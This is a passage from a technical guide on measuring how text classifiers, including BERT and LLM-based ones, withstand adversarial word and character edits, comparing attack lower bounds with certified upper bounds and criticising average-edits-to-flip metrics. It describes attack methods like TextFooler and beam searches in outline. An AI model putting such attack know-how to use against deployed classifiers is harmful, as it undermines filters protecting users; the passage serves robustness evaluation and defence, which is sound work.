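With one edit, the true rate for these texts is either 30% or 40%, depending on whether one edit can flip text 4. That text flipped after two edits, and no certificate rules out a flip with one. With four edits, texts 8 and 9 are unresolved.

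If an attack changes a text's predicted label within the certified number of edits, there is an error in the evaluation. The attack may have broken the edit rules, or the certificate may have been computed for a different classifier. Such texts are worth checking for before plotting anything.

### Several attacks and the attack frontier

Neither attack in the example exceeds 60% alone, but together they reach 70%, because only beam search flips text 6 and only greedy search flips text 7. Keeping the smallest count for each text never reduces the lower bound and can raise it. All the attacks must follow the same edit rules, because a count that combines word replacements with character changes has no clear unit.

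Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, did this on a large scale, with 102 implementations of 20 attacks. For each input, they took the smallest change that any attack found and treated these results as the work of a single best attack. Scionis and colleagues call the result the attack frontier. In terms of edits, it is

K_frontier(text) = the minimum of K_a(text) over all attacks a in the pool

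Both groups tested only image classifiers, but the definition works just as well for edit counts. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in attack code, and different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results. Attacks on text classifiers could have the same problems.

Running every attack at full strength takes many queries. Scionis and colleagues build a combination that needs fewer by repeatedly giving more queries to whichever attack moves the combined curve furthest toward the frontier per added query. Some attacks received only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because further queries rarely led to a smaller change.

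The frontier is still only a lower bound on M(k), and how close it comes depends on the pool of attacks. Ten greedy searches may all miss the same pairs of edits that work only together. A tester can add the attacks one at a time and record how many texts get a smaller edit count each time. If the last attack still lowers the count for many texts, the pool is too small. If it lowers none, the attacks may have found nearly everything, or they may all be missing the same edits.

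### Proofs that cover every permitted substitution

To certify a text without trying every edited version, a proof method has to bound the classifier's output over all of them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* uses interval bound propagation. For each number in a word's embedding, the method takes the lowest and highest values among the word and its permitted replacements. It then calculates bounds on each layer's output from the bounds on the layer before. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case within the final bounds, no permitted combination of replacements can change the predicted label.

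The ranges include combinations of values that no word has. Suppose "good" is represented as (1, 0) and "fine" as (0, 1). The method also allows for (1, 1), and if the classifier would fail at that point, the text gets no certificate, even though an attacker has no word with those values.

How much this matters depends on how developers trained the classifier. The study attacked convolutional classifiers on 1,000 film reviews with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and changes promising edited texts. The attack and the certificates give these limits on the misclassification rate:

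| Training | At least (attack) | At most (certificates) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 99.9% |
| With randomly reworded reviews added | 64.8% | 99.7% |
| Designed to make certificates possible | 25.0% | 25.8% |

The limits are less than a point apart for the third classifier, but so far apart for the second that the certificates provide almost no information. The third classifier's robustness came with a higher clean error, 19% compared with 11% under standard training.

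These figures assume an unlimited edit budget, so the attacker could replace every word that had a permitted replacement. They are still upper limits for the whole curve, since M(k) can't be higher at a smaller budget. Under these rules, the third classifier's curve can't exceed 25.8%. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

### Smoothing with random synonyms or deletions

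Interval bounds require a calculation for every type of layer in the network, while randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's answers. It creates many random variants of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common label. A small edit changes the mix of variants only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, create the variants by replacing each word with a random choice from a list of similar words. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the two words' lists mostly overlap. Let q be the smallest overlap between a word's list and that of any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. If the attacker replaces R words, no label's share of the votes can change by more than

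1 − (the product of the R smallest values of q)

The text is certified if the correct label's lead is more than twice the largest possible change in a label's vote share, because the attacker might move votes from the correct label to the runner-up. For example, with two replacements and overlaps of 90% and 95%, a label's share can change by up to 14.5 points, so the lead must be over 29 points. Ye and colleagues allowed the attacker to change every word and still certified a smoothed BERT classifier on 87.35% of film reviews.

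CERT-ED, by Huang and colleagues, creates variants by deleting each word with a fixed probability p. Suppose an attacker substitutes r words. With probability p^r, all r of them are deleted, and the remaining text is the same as it would have been without the attack. The shares of the votes can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. The certificate covers insertions and deletions as well, because substitutions turn out to be the worst case. The largest number of edits it can certify is

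r = ⌊log_p((2 − lead) / 2)⌋

where the lead is a cautious estimate of the gap between the top two labels, as a fraction of the votes. With a deletion rate of 90% and a lead of 0.9, r is five.

Even a unanimous vote can't push r above a fixed limit, which is six edits at a deletion rate of 90%. Here is that limit next to Huang and colleagues' results:

| Deletion rate | Highest possible r | Spam: accuracy | Spam: median r | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: median r |
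|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 97.8% | 3 | 89.6% | 1 |
| 90% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 | 88.3% | 2 |
| 95% | 13 | 97.8% | 10 | 85.6% | 3 |
| 99% | 68 | 84.2% | 25 | 68.0% | 6 |

A median of six means that certified accuracy at six edits is at least 50%, so M(6) is at most 50%. At seven edits, the upper bound jumps to 100% because no text can have a certificate for seven edits at that deletion rate. This jump comes from the method's arithmetic and is not evidence of a sudden weakness in the classifier.

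Deleting 99% of the words leaves only two or three of the 228 in a typical spam e-mail in this set, yet the classifier is still right 84% of the time. Accuracy falls more on film reviews, because a few words can decide the label.

Smoothing also helped against real attacks. TextFooler reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 36.2% on spam and 8.0% on film reviews, but with smoothing by deletion at 90%, accuracy under the same attack was 95.5% and 54.0%. On all five datasets, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK, the older substitution-only method, against all three attacks that replace words or change characters. But RanMASK did better on three of the five datasets against Clare and BAE-I, which can also insert words.

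The time limit may explain part of this. Each attack had ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED processes queries about three times as fast as RanMASK. On AG-News, Clare averaged 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK, so the search against CERT-ED was stronger. Searches of different strength may give two classifiers different lower bounds even if their true curves are the same.

The certificates from both kinds of smoothing are statistical because nobody can classify every possible variant. Huang and colleagues estimate the votes from 4,000 variants, and each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. For 200 texts, that means up to ten wrong certificates on average, although the actual number is probably much lower. A report should state the confidence level beside the upper bound.

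More recent work has mainly improved the proofs. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) increases the deletion rate for longer texts, which can lose more words and stay recognisable. On spam, the average number of certified edits rose from 5.0 with CERT-ED to 6.3, and to 12.4 with a version that tunes the rate for each range of lengths. Accuracy fell by less than a point. Attacks succeeded about as often as they did against CERT-ED. On 200 e-mails attacked with TextFooler, accuracy was 94% with AdaptDel and 95% with CERT-ED. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models by masking random words and replacing them with similar ones.

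### Why the certificate doesn't cover the original classifier

A smoothed classifier runs the original classifier on many variants of a text and returns the majority answer. The proof applies to that majority answer, not to the original classifier's answer on the text alone, which one edit may still change.

SAFER shows how large the difference can be. Ordinary BERT classified 91% of unedited film reviews correctly, but only 20.1% after an attack. If the certified accuracy of 87.35% applied to this model, no permitted attack could have lowered its accuracy below that figure.

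Both edges of the band must therefore come from the same classifier. If the smoothed version will be in use, the tester has to attack that version, which is slow because every query requires many runs of the original classifier. Huang and colleagues used 100 variants per query in their attacks, but 1,000 for ordinary predictions. A flip in a vote of 100 may disappear in a vote of 1,000, so the tester should repeat the vote at full size before recording the flip.

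### Checking every one-word edit

At k = 1, it is sometimes possible to try every edit. A 180-word review with ten substitutes per word has 1,800 versions with one edit, but 1.6 million with two. When every text is checked this way, M(1) is exact and the band has zero width at that point.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, ran such a check with characters as the unit. They allowed insertions, deletions and replacements, which gave up to 85,686 edited versions of a single news story. They also ran the attack Charmer and calculated certificates, so their results show a real band. For one type of small convolutional classifier, with a clean error of 25.2%, the misclassification rates were:

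| Character edits | Attack (lower bound) | Every version tried | Certificates (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 37.9% | 61.2% |
| 2 | 53.5% | too slow | 86.1% |

At one edit, the attack missed about one story in a thousand. Across four datasets and three types of classifier, its result was never more than 0.2 points from the exact answer. Almost all of the band's width came from the weakness of the proof. The same is probably true at two edits, although there are far more combinations that the attack could miss.

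The certificate in this study covers the classifier itself, without voting or sampling. It uses an upper limit, G, on how much one edit can change the correct label's lead over another label. If the lead is m, the classifier withstands at least ⌊m/G⌋ edits, so a lead of 2.7 with G = 1 guarantees at least two. Certifying a story took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edited version.

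However, G has to be small, which requires special training. On film-review sentences, an ordinary classifier reached 87% accuracy with no certificates, while one with G fixed at 1 reached 67% accuracy and had certificates for 7% of sentences. The method also doesn't yet work for transformers such as BERT.

Checking every one-word edit can take too much computation if any word in the vocabulary may replace any other. *Single Word Change is All You Need* describes classifiers with 30,000-word vocabularies and datasets of 10,000 sentences averaging 30 words, which makes about nine billion edited sentences. The study therefore uses the gradient to rank the replacements by their likely effect. It stops after a set number of failures in a row, but the result would be exact without this early stop.

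The study's measure of robustness, ρ, is easy to confuse with robust accuracy at k = 1. It pairs each correctly classified sentence with each word in the vocabulary, and gives the share of pairs in which the word doesn't flip the sentence's classification, whichever word it replaces. If each sentence can be flipped by 300 of the 30,000 words in the vocabulary, ρ is 99%, even though an attacker can flip every sentence with one edit. For the curve, the tester needs the share of sentences that at least one word can flip.

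The same study shows that an ordinary attack can badly underestimate M(1). Clare flipped 90.0% of film-review sentences, and 66.2% of those flips changed only one word, so it flipped about 60% of sentences with a single edit. An attack designed to change only one word flipped 93.5%. The two attacks choose replacements by different rules, so not all of the difference is due to the search.

A proof can sometimes replace the enumeration. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* measures a word's safe radius, which is how far its embedding can move before the prediction may change. This radius is a distance rather than a number of edits, but if a proven lower limit on it exceeds the greatest distance between any two words' embeddings, no replacement for that word can change the prediction. For some film reviews, this was true of every word taken one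 at a time, so the study proved them safe from any single-word replacement, including ones that make no sense.

### What a plateau means

Many curves rise and then flatten, as B's did after three edits in the 20-text example. This plateau may reflect real robustness, but the attack may also have run out of replacements, reached a limit on time or queries, or been bad at finding flips.

The first thing to check is the recorded reason why the search stopped on each text. Under strict rules, many searches run out of permitted replacements. In the interval-bound study, 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary had none. If a curve levels off because of such failures, the plateau describes the classifier only under those rules.

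If the searches reached a time or query limit, the plateau may not be evidence of the classifier's robustness. On SatNews, a set of long articles, every Clare attack on CERT-ED ran out of time. Huang and colleagues counted timeouts as failed attacks, so accuracy under attack was 93.2%, the same as before the attack. A curve from these results would be flat from zero edits onwards. If the tester resumes a sample of the searches and many texts then flip, the limit caused at least part of the plateau.

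If the searches finished normally, the next step is to run a different attack, under the same rules, on the texts the first attack failed to flip. New flips show that the first search was too weak. If there are none, only a certificate or an exhaustive check can show that the robustness is real.

The specially trained classifier in the interval-bound study is a convincing example of real robustness. The genetic attack usually either flipped a review's classification by changing a couple of words or failed, so a curve of its results would level off early. The certificates confirm that most of this plateau is real, because they leave less than 1% of reviews undecided even when the attacker can change every replaceable word.

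In Carlini and colleagues' unlimited-budget check, an attack on images should succeed on every input because it can replace the whole picture. The same is true for text if any word can replace any other and some text of the same length gets a different label, since the attacker can turn the input into that text word by word. If an attack's success rate stays below 100% under these conditions, it has missed edits that change the label.

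With synonym rules, 100% misclassification may be impossible. A review with five replaceable words and three synonyms for each has only 1,023 edited versions. If the classifier is right on all of them, no attack can succeed, whatever its budget. For texts this short, the tester can try every version and get the exact K.

For longer texts, a tester can keep the search but change the replacement rules so that a flip must exist:

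1. Choose a correctly classified text on which the attack failed.
2. Find another text of the same length that the classifier gives a different label.
3. At each position, make the second text's word the only permitted replacement.
4. Remove the edit cap and run the attack again.

Replacing every word produces the second text, so at least one flip must exist. If the attack fails on many such pairs, its failures under the synonym rules are weak evidence of robustness. A greedy search may fail because it rejects every replacement that doesn't immediately lower the correct label's probability. Success on these pairs is less informative, because flips under the synonym rules may be much rarer and harder to find.

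## What the mean number of edits to flip hides

Papers on text attacks often print an average beside the success rate: the number of edits the attack made, or the percentage of words it changed. The average usually covers only the texts that the attack flipped, which makes it a mean over successes:

mean over successes = average of K over texts with 1 ≤ K ≤ B

Failures don't count, and neither do texts that the classifier got wrong before any edit.

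For the 20-text example, with its cap of ten edits, the calculation is short:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts flipped | 15 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| Edits in those texts | 66 | 12 |
| Mean over successes | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| M(3) | 40% | 40% |
| M(10) | 85% | 40% |

B's misclassification curve is never above A's and is lower from four edits onwards, yet the mean makes A look more than twice as robust as B.

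### Why the more robust classifier has the lower mean

Suppose that each of the six texts that flip for both classifiers takes the same number of edits for A as for B. The other nine flip for A after four to nine edits, which adds 54 edits to A's total. They never flip for B, so B's mean excludes them as failed attacks and covers only the six easiest texts.

We can turn A into B step by step. Suppose A's developers make it withstand the hardest texts first:

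| Texts that A now withstands | Mean over successes | M(10) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra texts | 4.4 | 85% |
| The text that took nine edits | 4.1 | 80% |
| All that took more than six edits | 3.5 | 70% |
| All that took more than five edits | 3.0 | 60% |
| All that took more than three edits | 2.0 | 40% |

Every step makes the classifier more robust but lowers the mean. If the developers had protected the six easiest texts instead, the mean would have risen from 4.4 to 6.0. Protecting a text raises the mean if flipping it took fewer edits than average and lowers the mean if it took more.

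The mean can also be calculated from the attack success rate F(k):

mean over successes = sum over k from 0 to B − 1 of (1 − F(k) / F(B))

For B, the terms are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and then zeros, and they add up to 2.0. Dividing by F(B) rescales every curve to end at 100%, as in the plot of flipped texts only, so the mean depends on the curve's shape but not its height.

### Longer searches and better attacks

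The cap changes the mean too. With a cap of five edits, the attack flips ten texts for A, with a mean of 3.0. With a cap of ten, the same attack on the same classifier has a mean of 4.4. Lowering the cap to five removes the texts that take more than five edits from the average. A classifier that resisted the attack on those texts would remove them too, so the mean alone doesn't show whether the classifier is more robust or the search was shorter.

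Raising the cap never lowers the mean if the search otherwise follows the same path, because each new flip takes more edits than any flip found under the lower cap. But it doesn't raise every classifier's mean equally. A and B both have a mean of 2.0 at a cap of three, and B's stays at 2.0 at every cap up to ten.

An experiment by Liang and colleagues seems to show the same effect in practice. They ran PivotAttack against a recurrent network on MR, a set of film reviews that average 18 words. One version of the attack could change at most 10% of the words, while in the other the limit could rise above 10% as long as queries remained. The looser limit raised the success rate from 47.2% to 50.6% and the average share of words changed from 4.8% to 5.1%. Judged only by the average share of words changed, the network would appear slightly more robust under the looser limit.

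A better attack can cause the same mistake. Suppose a new attack on B flips the same six texts with the same edits, and two more texts with nine and ten edits. The success rate rises from 33% to 44%, but the two extra failures also raise the mean from 2.0 to 3.9, which makes B look almost twice as robust.

The new flips didn't have to take so many edits to raise the mean, because any flip that takes more edits than the current mean will raise it. For B, three edits would have been enough. A better attack can also lower the mean, for example by finding a two-edit flip where the old attack needed three. So you can't tell from the means alone which of two attacks on the same classifier is better.

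### What the software averages

OpenAttack, another Python library for testing text classifiers, averages each measure over only the texts that have a value for it. Queries and running time have a value for every text, so their averages include failed attacks.

Another measure includes failures only if it returns a value for them. When an attack fails, there is no edited text to compare with the original, so a modification rate can't be calculated. In OpenAttack's basic template for a measure, the function that runs after an attack returns nothing by default. If a modification rate returns nothing for failures, its mean covers only successes, with no warning in the output.

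In that case, a summary for B would average the queries over 18 attacked texts but the edits over six. Dividing one average by the other would not give the number of queries per edit.

A measure can also include failed attacks. The example in OpenAttack's *Customized Measurement* reports the length of the original text, which exists whether or not the attack succeeded. A tester can likewise write a measure of edits that returns a value for failed attacks, but must first decide how to set that value.

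TextAttack's documentation doesn't make clear whether its average percentage of words changed includes failed attacks. In its example run, DeepWordBug changed 15.5% of words on average "among the 157 successful attacks", but only 128 of the 157 attacks succeeded. The mean over successful attacks is 15.5% if the average covers only those 128, but 15.5 × 157/128, or 19.0%, if it covers all 157 with each failure counted as zero. The documentation describes words changed "to alter the prediction", which suggests that the average covers only successful attacks. A tester with the saved results can check by recalculating the average.

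Counting failed attacks as zero edits would be worse than leaving them out. B's mean would be 12/18, or 0.67 edits, and each additional failed attack would lower it further.

### Does PivotAttack need larger edits?

Papers that introduce attacks usually treat a low average as a virtue, because smaller edits are harder to notice. Liang and colleagues compare PivotAttack with seven other attacks, including *LimeAttack* (2023). LimeAttack estimates the importance of each word with LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions, and then runs a beam search. With 100 queries per text, the results include these two comparisons:

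| Classifier and texts | Attack | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR film reviews | PivotAttack | 51.5% | 6.0% |
| | LimeAttack | 48.8% | 5.1% |
| Recurrent network, Yelp reviews | PivotAttack | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| | LimeAttack | 11.9% | 2.5% |

Liang and colleagues define the perturbation rate for a single text but don't specify which texts their average covers. It most likely covers only the flipped ones. In the version with a fixed limit of 10%, the attack flipped 47.2% of the texts and the average was 4.8%. If failures had counted as zero, the flipped texts would have averaged 4.8/0.472, or 10.2%, which is above the limit.

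On the film reviews, PivotAttack has both the higher success rate and the higher average. It might be using more edits than LimeAttack on the same reviews, or it might be flipping additional reviews that are harder. A reader can test the second explanation by assuming that PivotAttack flipped every review that LimeAttack flipped, with the same share of words changed. The additional reviews would then need an average of

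(51.5 × 6.0 − 48.8 × 5.1) / (51.5 − 48.8) ≈ 22% of words

In an 18-word review, that is four words, while the published averages correspond to about one. In a four- or five-word review, it is only one word, so the explanation would work if most of the additional flips were in very short reviews. Otherwise, PivotAttack must have changed more words in some of the reviews that both attacks flipped, or the two attacks flipped rather different sets of reviews. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

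The Yelp results are easier to interpret because PivotAttack flipped more reviews than LimeAttack, with a lower average. Suppose again that PivotAttack's flips include all of LimeAttack's. Even if all of PivotAttack's edits had gone into the reviews both flipped, its average on those reviews would be 16.8 × 1.4/11.9, or about 2.0%, still below LimeAttack's 2.5%. A lower average is therefore much better evidence that an attack needs few edits when the attack also flips more texts, because failing on hard texts lowers the average too.

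### A reversal that isn't one

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) compare classifiers by the number of words changed in successful attacks. They attacked a recurrent network, a BERT classifier and a RoBERTa classifier on five tasks, such as spotting propaganda and rumours. RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT, and this version had been adversarially trained, with attacked texts added to its training data. Their beam search flipped the classification of 6,503 texts, a success rate of 97.16%.

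Most flips took one edit. The recurrent network had the most flips with one to three edits, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. The order was reversed for flips with four or more edits. Fazla and colleagues take this as a sign that flipping a more robust model's prediction requires more extensive changes.

That reading is reasonable, but a careless reader could take the reversal to mean that the recurrent network is the most robust of the three against larger edits. The reversal is mostly arithmetic. All three classifiers faced the same texts, and nearly every text flipped, so a classifier with fewer flips at low edit counts must have more at high ones. In an invented case with 100 texts, all of which flip eventually, the counts might look like this:

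| | Weaker classifier | Stronger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flips with one to three edits | 90 | 70 |
| Flips with four or more edits | 10 | 30 |
| Flipped within three edits | 90% | 70% |
| Flipped at any budget | 100% | 100% |

The order of the bars reverses, but the stronger classifier's curve may never rise above the weaker one's. Each bar is the height of one step in the curve, and a robust classifier can have tall steps at large budgets because fewer of its inputs flip at small ones.

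The few failed attacks also matter. The study's running times imply 6,693 attacks, so about 190 texts are missing from the histogram, and they aren't spread evenly. On rumour detection, the attack succeeded on 80% of texts against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa, compared with 100% against the recurrent network. Over all five tasks, it failed on roughly 100 texts against BERT and about 65 against RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa seems the more robust of the two when the edit budget is small.

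Even that comparison depends on the search, which Fazla and colleagues tuned separately for each classifier and task. On rumour detection, it kept 10 candidate versions at each step against BERT and 20 against RoBERTa, so some of the failed attacks on BERT may reflect the narrower search. The search also collects several flipped versions of each text and keeps the one closest in meaning to the original, which may not be the one with the fewest edits.

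Fazla and colleagues also use the average share of words changed to estimate how difficult a task is. They count the classification of news articles by style among the simpler tasks, partly because successful attacks changed only 4.8% of words on average. But the articles average 314 words (the paper once gives 1,972 words, but that is the number of characters), so 4.8% is about 15 words. The propaganda passages average 22 words, so even a fifth of a passage is four or five words. An attacker limited to a fixed number of edits might find the news articles harder.

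### Reading the average as robustness

Studies of defences, by contrast, treat a high average as a good result. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* interprets higher replacement rates as greater robustness, because the attack "needs to replace more words to fool the model".

The defence in this study trains BERT to represent a text and an adversarially reworded version of it similarly, before it learns the labels. The study compares ordinary BERT with four other training recipes, which use this contrastive training, a version of it based on machine translation, adversarial training, or a combination. Four recipes, four datasets and four attacks give 64 comparisons.

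The attack success rate is lower than for ordinary BERT in all 64 cases. The replacement rate is higher in 53, the same in one and lower in ten. The study treats a higher replacement rate as a sign of greater robustness. That usually gives the right answer here, but in ten cases it would rank ordinary BERT above a classifier that the same attack flips less often.

Some individual results show how weak the signal can be:

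| Dataset and attack | Training | Success rate | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, TextFooler | ordinary | 87.6% | 25.7% |
| | adversarial | 25.1% | 29.3% |
| IMDB, BAE-R | ordinary | 54.0% | 3.0% |
| | contrastive | 48.0% | 2.3% |
| DBpedia, Geometry Attack | adversarial | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| | contrastive and adversarial | 12.4% | 20.1% |

On AG's News, adversarial training cut the attack's success rate by more than 60 points, while the replacement rate rose by less than four. The replacement rate averages over only the quarter of texts that still flipped, so it leaves out the texts that the training protected.

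The two measures conflict on IMDB. If the reviews that flipped under both kinds of training took the same edits each time, the newly protected reviews would have needed changes to 8.6% of their words, almost three times the average. In this pattern, which also separates A from B, a defence protects hard texts and the mean falls.

The disagreement is most common when the study adds contrastive training to adversarial training. The success rate falls in all 16 comparisons, but the replacement rate also falls in 11 of them, stays the same in one and rises in only four. The study suggests this may be because the adversarial training used only the Geometry Attack, whose edits may differ from those of the other three attacks. That can't explain the DBpedia result, where the replacement rate fell under the Geometry Attack itself. Hard texts dropping out of the average could explain that result and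 the others. Many of the differences are only a few tenths of a point, though, so some may be due to chance.

The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the success rates support it. Each attack had the same edit limit for every version of the classifier, and the study relies on the success rates for a fair comparison. When the two measures disagreed, it rightly went by the success rate.

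### When the average is the right number

The mean over successes is still useful because it shows how much of the text an attack changes when it works. A moderator who wonders whether readers would notice the edits needs to know only about the texts that got past the filter. The same is true of a developer designing a detector for edited texts, or a tester planning how many edited words human annotators will have to judge.

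The average should come with the number of flips and the edit cap, so that readers are less likely to take it as a measure of robustness. For B, the sentence might be, "The attack flipped 6 of 18 texts within ten edits, using 2.0 edits on average in those six."

The mean is a good summary of robustness when the attack never fails, because it then covers every input. Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as the most useful single number for an unbounded attack, which should always succeed eventually. They define the underlying quantity as the average, over all inputs, of the smallest change that produces an error.

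Text attacks under synonym rules often can't flip every text, and a single text that can't be flipped makes the mean number of edits over all texts infinite.

Leaving out even a few failures can noticeably lower the mean. Suppose that an attack flips 97 of 100 texts with two edits on average, but fails to flip the other three within the 20 edits allowed. Those three would need at least 21 edits each, so the mean for all 100 texts is at least (97 × 2 + 3 × 21)/100, or 2.57. The mean over successes is therefore at least 22% too low. The exact error depends on how many edits the three texts would take.

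### Averaging over texts that both attacks flipped

A common-sense remedy is to compare two attacks only on the texts that both of them flipped. Here are three invented texts, with a cap of five edits:

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 edit | 1 edit |
| Text 2 | 2 edits | 3 edits |
| Text 3 | 4 edits | none within five |
| Mean over successes | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Mean over shared successes | 1.5 | 2.0 |

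The second attack never needs fewer edits than the first, but its mean over successes is lower because it failed to flip the hardest text. On the two texts that both attacks flipped, the first attack has the lower mean, which ranks the attacks correctly.

Comparing means only on shared texts also works for the two attacks on B. The new attack's mean falls from 3.9 to 2.0 on the six texts that both attacks flipped, the same as the old attack's. Because equal means make the two attacks look equally good, the report should also give the number of texts that both attacks flipped, that only one flipped and that neither flipped. For B, these numbers are six, two and ten.

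However, the shared mean tends to understate the difference between attacks, because an attack is most likely to fail on the texts where it does much worse than the other, and the texts it fails on drop out of the comparison. Suppose the second attack would have needed eight edits for the third text. Over all three texts, it would then average 4.0 edits against the first attack's 2.3, a gap of 1.7 instead of 0.5.

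Published averages aren't enough to calculate the mean number of edits over the texts that two attacks both flipped. On the MR film reviews, for example, PivotAttack succeeded on 51.5% of the attacked reviews and LimeAttack on 48.8%, so the share that both flipped could be anywhere from 0.3% to 48.8%. Comparing their mean edits on the same reviews requires the results for each review.

With three or more attacks, comparing them in pairs can produce a circle:

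| | Attack P | Attack Q | Attack R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 2 edits | 3 edits | none |
| Text 2 | none | 2 edits | 3 edits |
| Text 3 | 3 edits | none | 2 edits |

P beats Q on the text they share, Q beats R and R beats P. Comparing the attacks only on texts that all of them flipped would avoid this circle, but this example has no such texts. In real comparisons, the weakest attack limits how many such texts there are. On Yelp reviews, the least successful of the eight attacks that Liang and colleagues tested flipped 2.9% of texts for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model. With 1,000 reviews in the test set, the eight attacks can have at most about 29 flipped reviews in common. Adding a ninth attack could reduce that number further and change the averages of the other eight.

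Comparing two classifiers only on the texts flipped for both can fail completely. A and B share six flipped texts, on which B's mean is 2.0 edits. A's mean on those texts can't be lower than 2.0, because its six easiest flips took 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 edits, and it could be as high as 6.8 if the shared texts include harder ones for A. B can therefore at best tie, although it withstands the attack on nine texts that A does not. Those nine texts are the main evidence that B is more robust, and the comparison excludes all of them.

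## Summary numbers that keep the failures, and comparisons between curves

To keep every attacked text in the average, the tester has to assign a number to each failed attack. The obvious choice is the cap, because the attack reached it without flipping the classifier's label.

### The restricted mean

The restricted mean is the average edits to flip over all attacked texts, with each failure counted at the cap:

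restricted mean = average of min(K, B) over the initially correct texts

In the formulas, B is the cap (ten edits in the 20-text example), not classifier B. For classifier A, the 15 flips took 66 edits in total and the three failures count as ten each, so the restricted mean is (66 + 30)/18, or 5.33. For classifier B it is (12 + 120)/18, or 7.33, so the more robust classifier now has the higher number.

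The attack success rates give the same result:

restricted mean = sum over k from 0 to B − 1 of (1 − F(k))

To see why, we can give each text one point for every budget from zero to nine at which it is still unflipped. A text that flips at three edits gets three points, for budgets zero, one and two, and a failure gets all ten. Adding up the points by budget instead of by text gives the sum. For A, the numbers of unflipped texts at budgets zero to nine are 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3, which add up to 96, and 96/18 is 5.33.

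The measure comes from medicine. *Restricted mean survival time*, a paper on clinical trials, defines it as the area under the survival curve up to a chosen time and suggests reading it as life expectancy over that period. Over ten edits, A's texts have a life expectancy of 5.33 edits.

If some searches stopped early, a Kaplan–Meier curve can provide the values of 1 − F(k). *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* estimates the restricted mean this way. For the ten invented texts, three of which had their searches stopped early, the restricted mean is 5.58. Counting those three at the cap, as if they had withstood all ten edits, would give 6.6. Counting them at two edits, where their searches stopped, would give 4.2, which is impossible because each of them needs at least three edits, so the mean must be at least 4.5.

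The restricted mean leaves out texts that the classifier got wrong before any edit. Counting those texts as zero gives an average over all tested texts, which equals the restricted mean multiplied by the clean accuracy. This average is 4.8 for A and 6.6 for B. It is better for comparing classifiers with different clean errors, because the restricted mean rises when a classifier misclassifies its most fragile texts before any edit.

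### Recovering it from published tables

If the cap is known and the same for every text, a published success rate and mean over successes are enough to calculate the restricted mean. A share F(B) of the attacked texts flipped, and the rest count as B edits each, so

restricted mean = F(B) × mean over successes + (1 − F(B)) × B

For classifier A, this is 83.3% × 4.4 + 16.7% × 10, or 5.33 again.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) tested two versions of the attack Charmer, a full one and a faster one that tries changes at only one position per step. Both could make up to ten character edits. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the results against BERT were:

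| Version | Attack success | Published mean edits | Restricted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89.55% | 1.36 | 2.26 |
| Full | 97.01% | 1.55 | 1.80 |

A stronger attack has a lower restricted mean. The fast version looks stronger by the published mean, but the full version is stronger after the conversion. The conversion assumes that the published mean leaves out failures. It almost certainly does, because counting the fast version's failures at ten edits would give a mean of at least 1.94, which is higher than the published one. In the study's nine other comparisons of the two versions, the full version has the lower mean and at least as high a success rate, so it ranks higher without the conversion.

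The lowest mean for that task, 1.18 edits, comes from an older attack that flipped only 62.2% of the texts. A reader can't use a cap of ten to convert this figure, because the study ran rival attacks at their default settings, which have their own limits.

The formula also works with percentages. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) let a genetic algorithm change up to 20% of the words in film reviews and 25% in a sentence-pair task like the one above. Jin and colleagues report success rates for this attack of 97.0% on the reviews, with 14.7% of words changed, and 70.0% on the sentence pairs, with 23.0% changed. The restricted means are therefore 14.9% and 23.6%.

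The second figure makes an attack that flipped 70% of the texts look almost useless, because an attack that never succeeded would score 25%. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, make the same objection to averaging computer running times under a time limit, because runs that hit the limit count almost the same as runs that finished just before it. Here, a flip at exactly the cap counts the same as a failure. Counting failures at B + 1, the smallest value they could have, separates the two by only one edit.

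Sometimes the conversion isn't possible. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) limits the attack to 50 replaced words in a film review and 25 in a news story, but reports the average share of words replaced. To combine the limit with the average, a reader would need the lengths of the texts, including those on which the attack failed.

### When curves cross

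B's curve is never above A's, so the restricted mean ranks B as at least as robust at every cap. Curves that cross are harder to summarise. Suppose a classifier C gets the same 18 texts right before any edits, and the attack needs exactly six edits to flip each one. C's misclassification rate is 10% up to five edits and 100% from six onwards, while B's is 40% from three edits onwards.

| Cap | B: restricted mean | C: restricted mean |
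|---|---|---|
| 5 edits | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 edits | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 edits | 7.33 | 6.00 |

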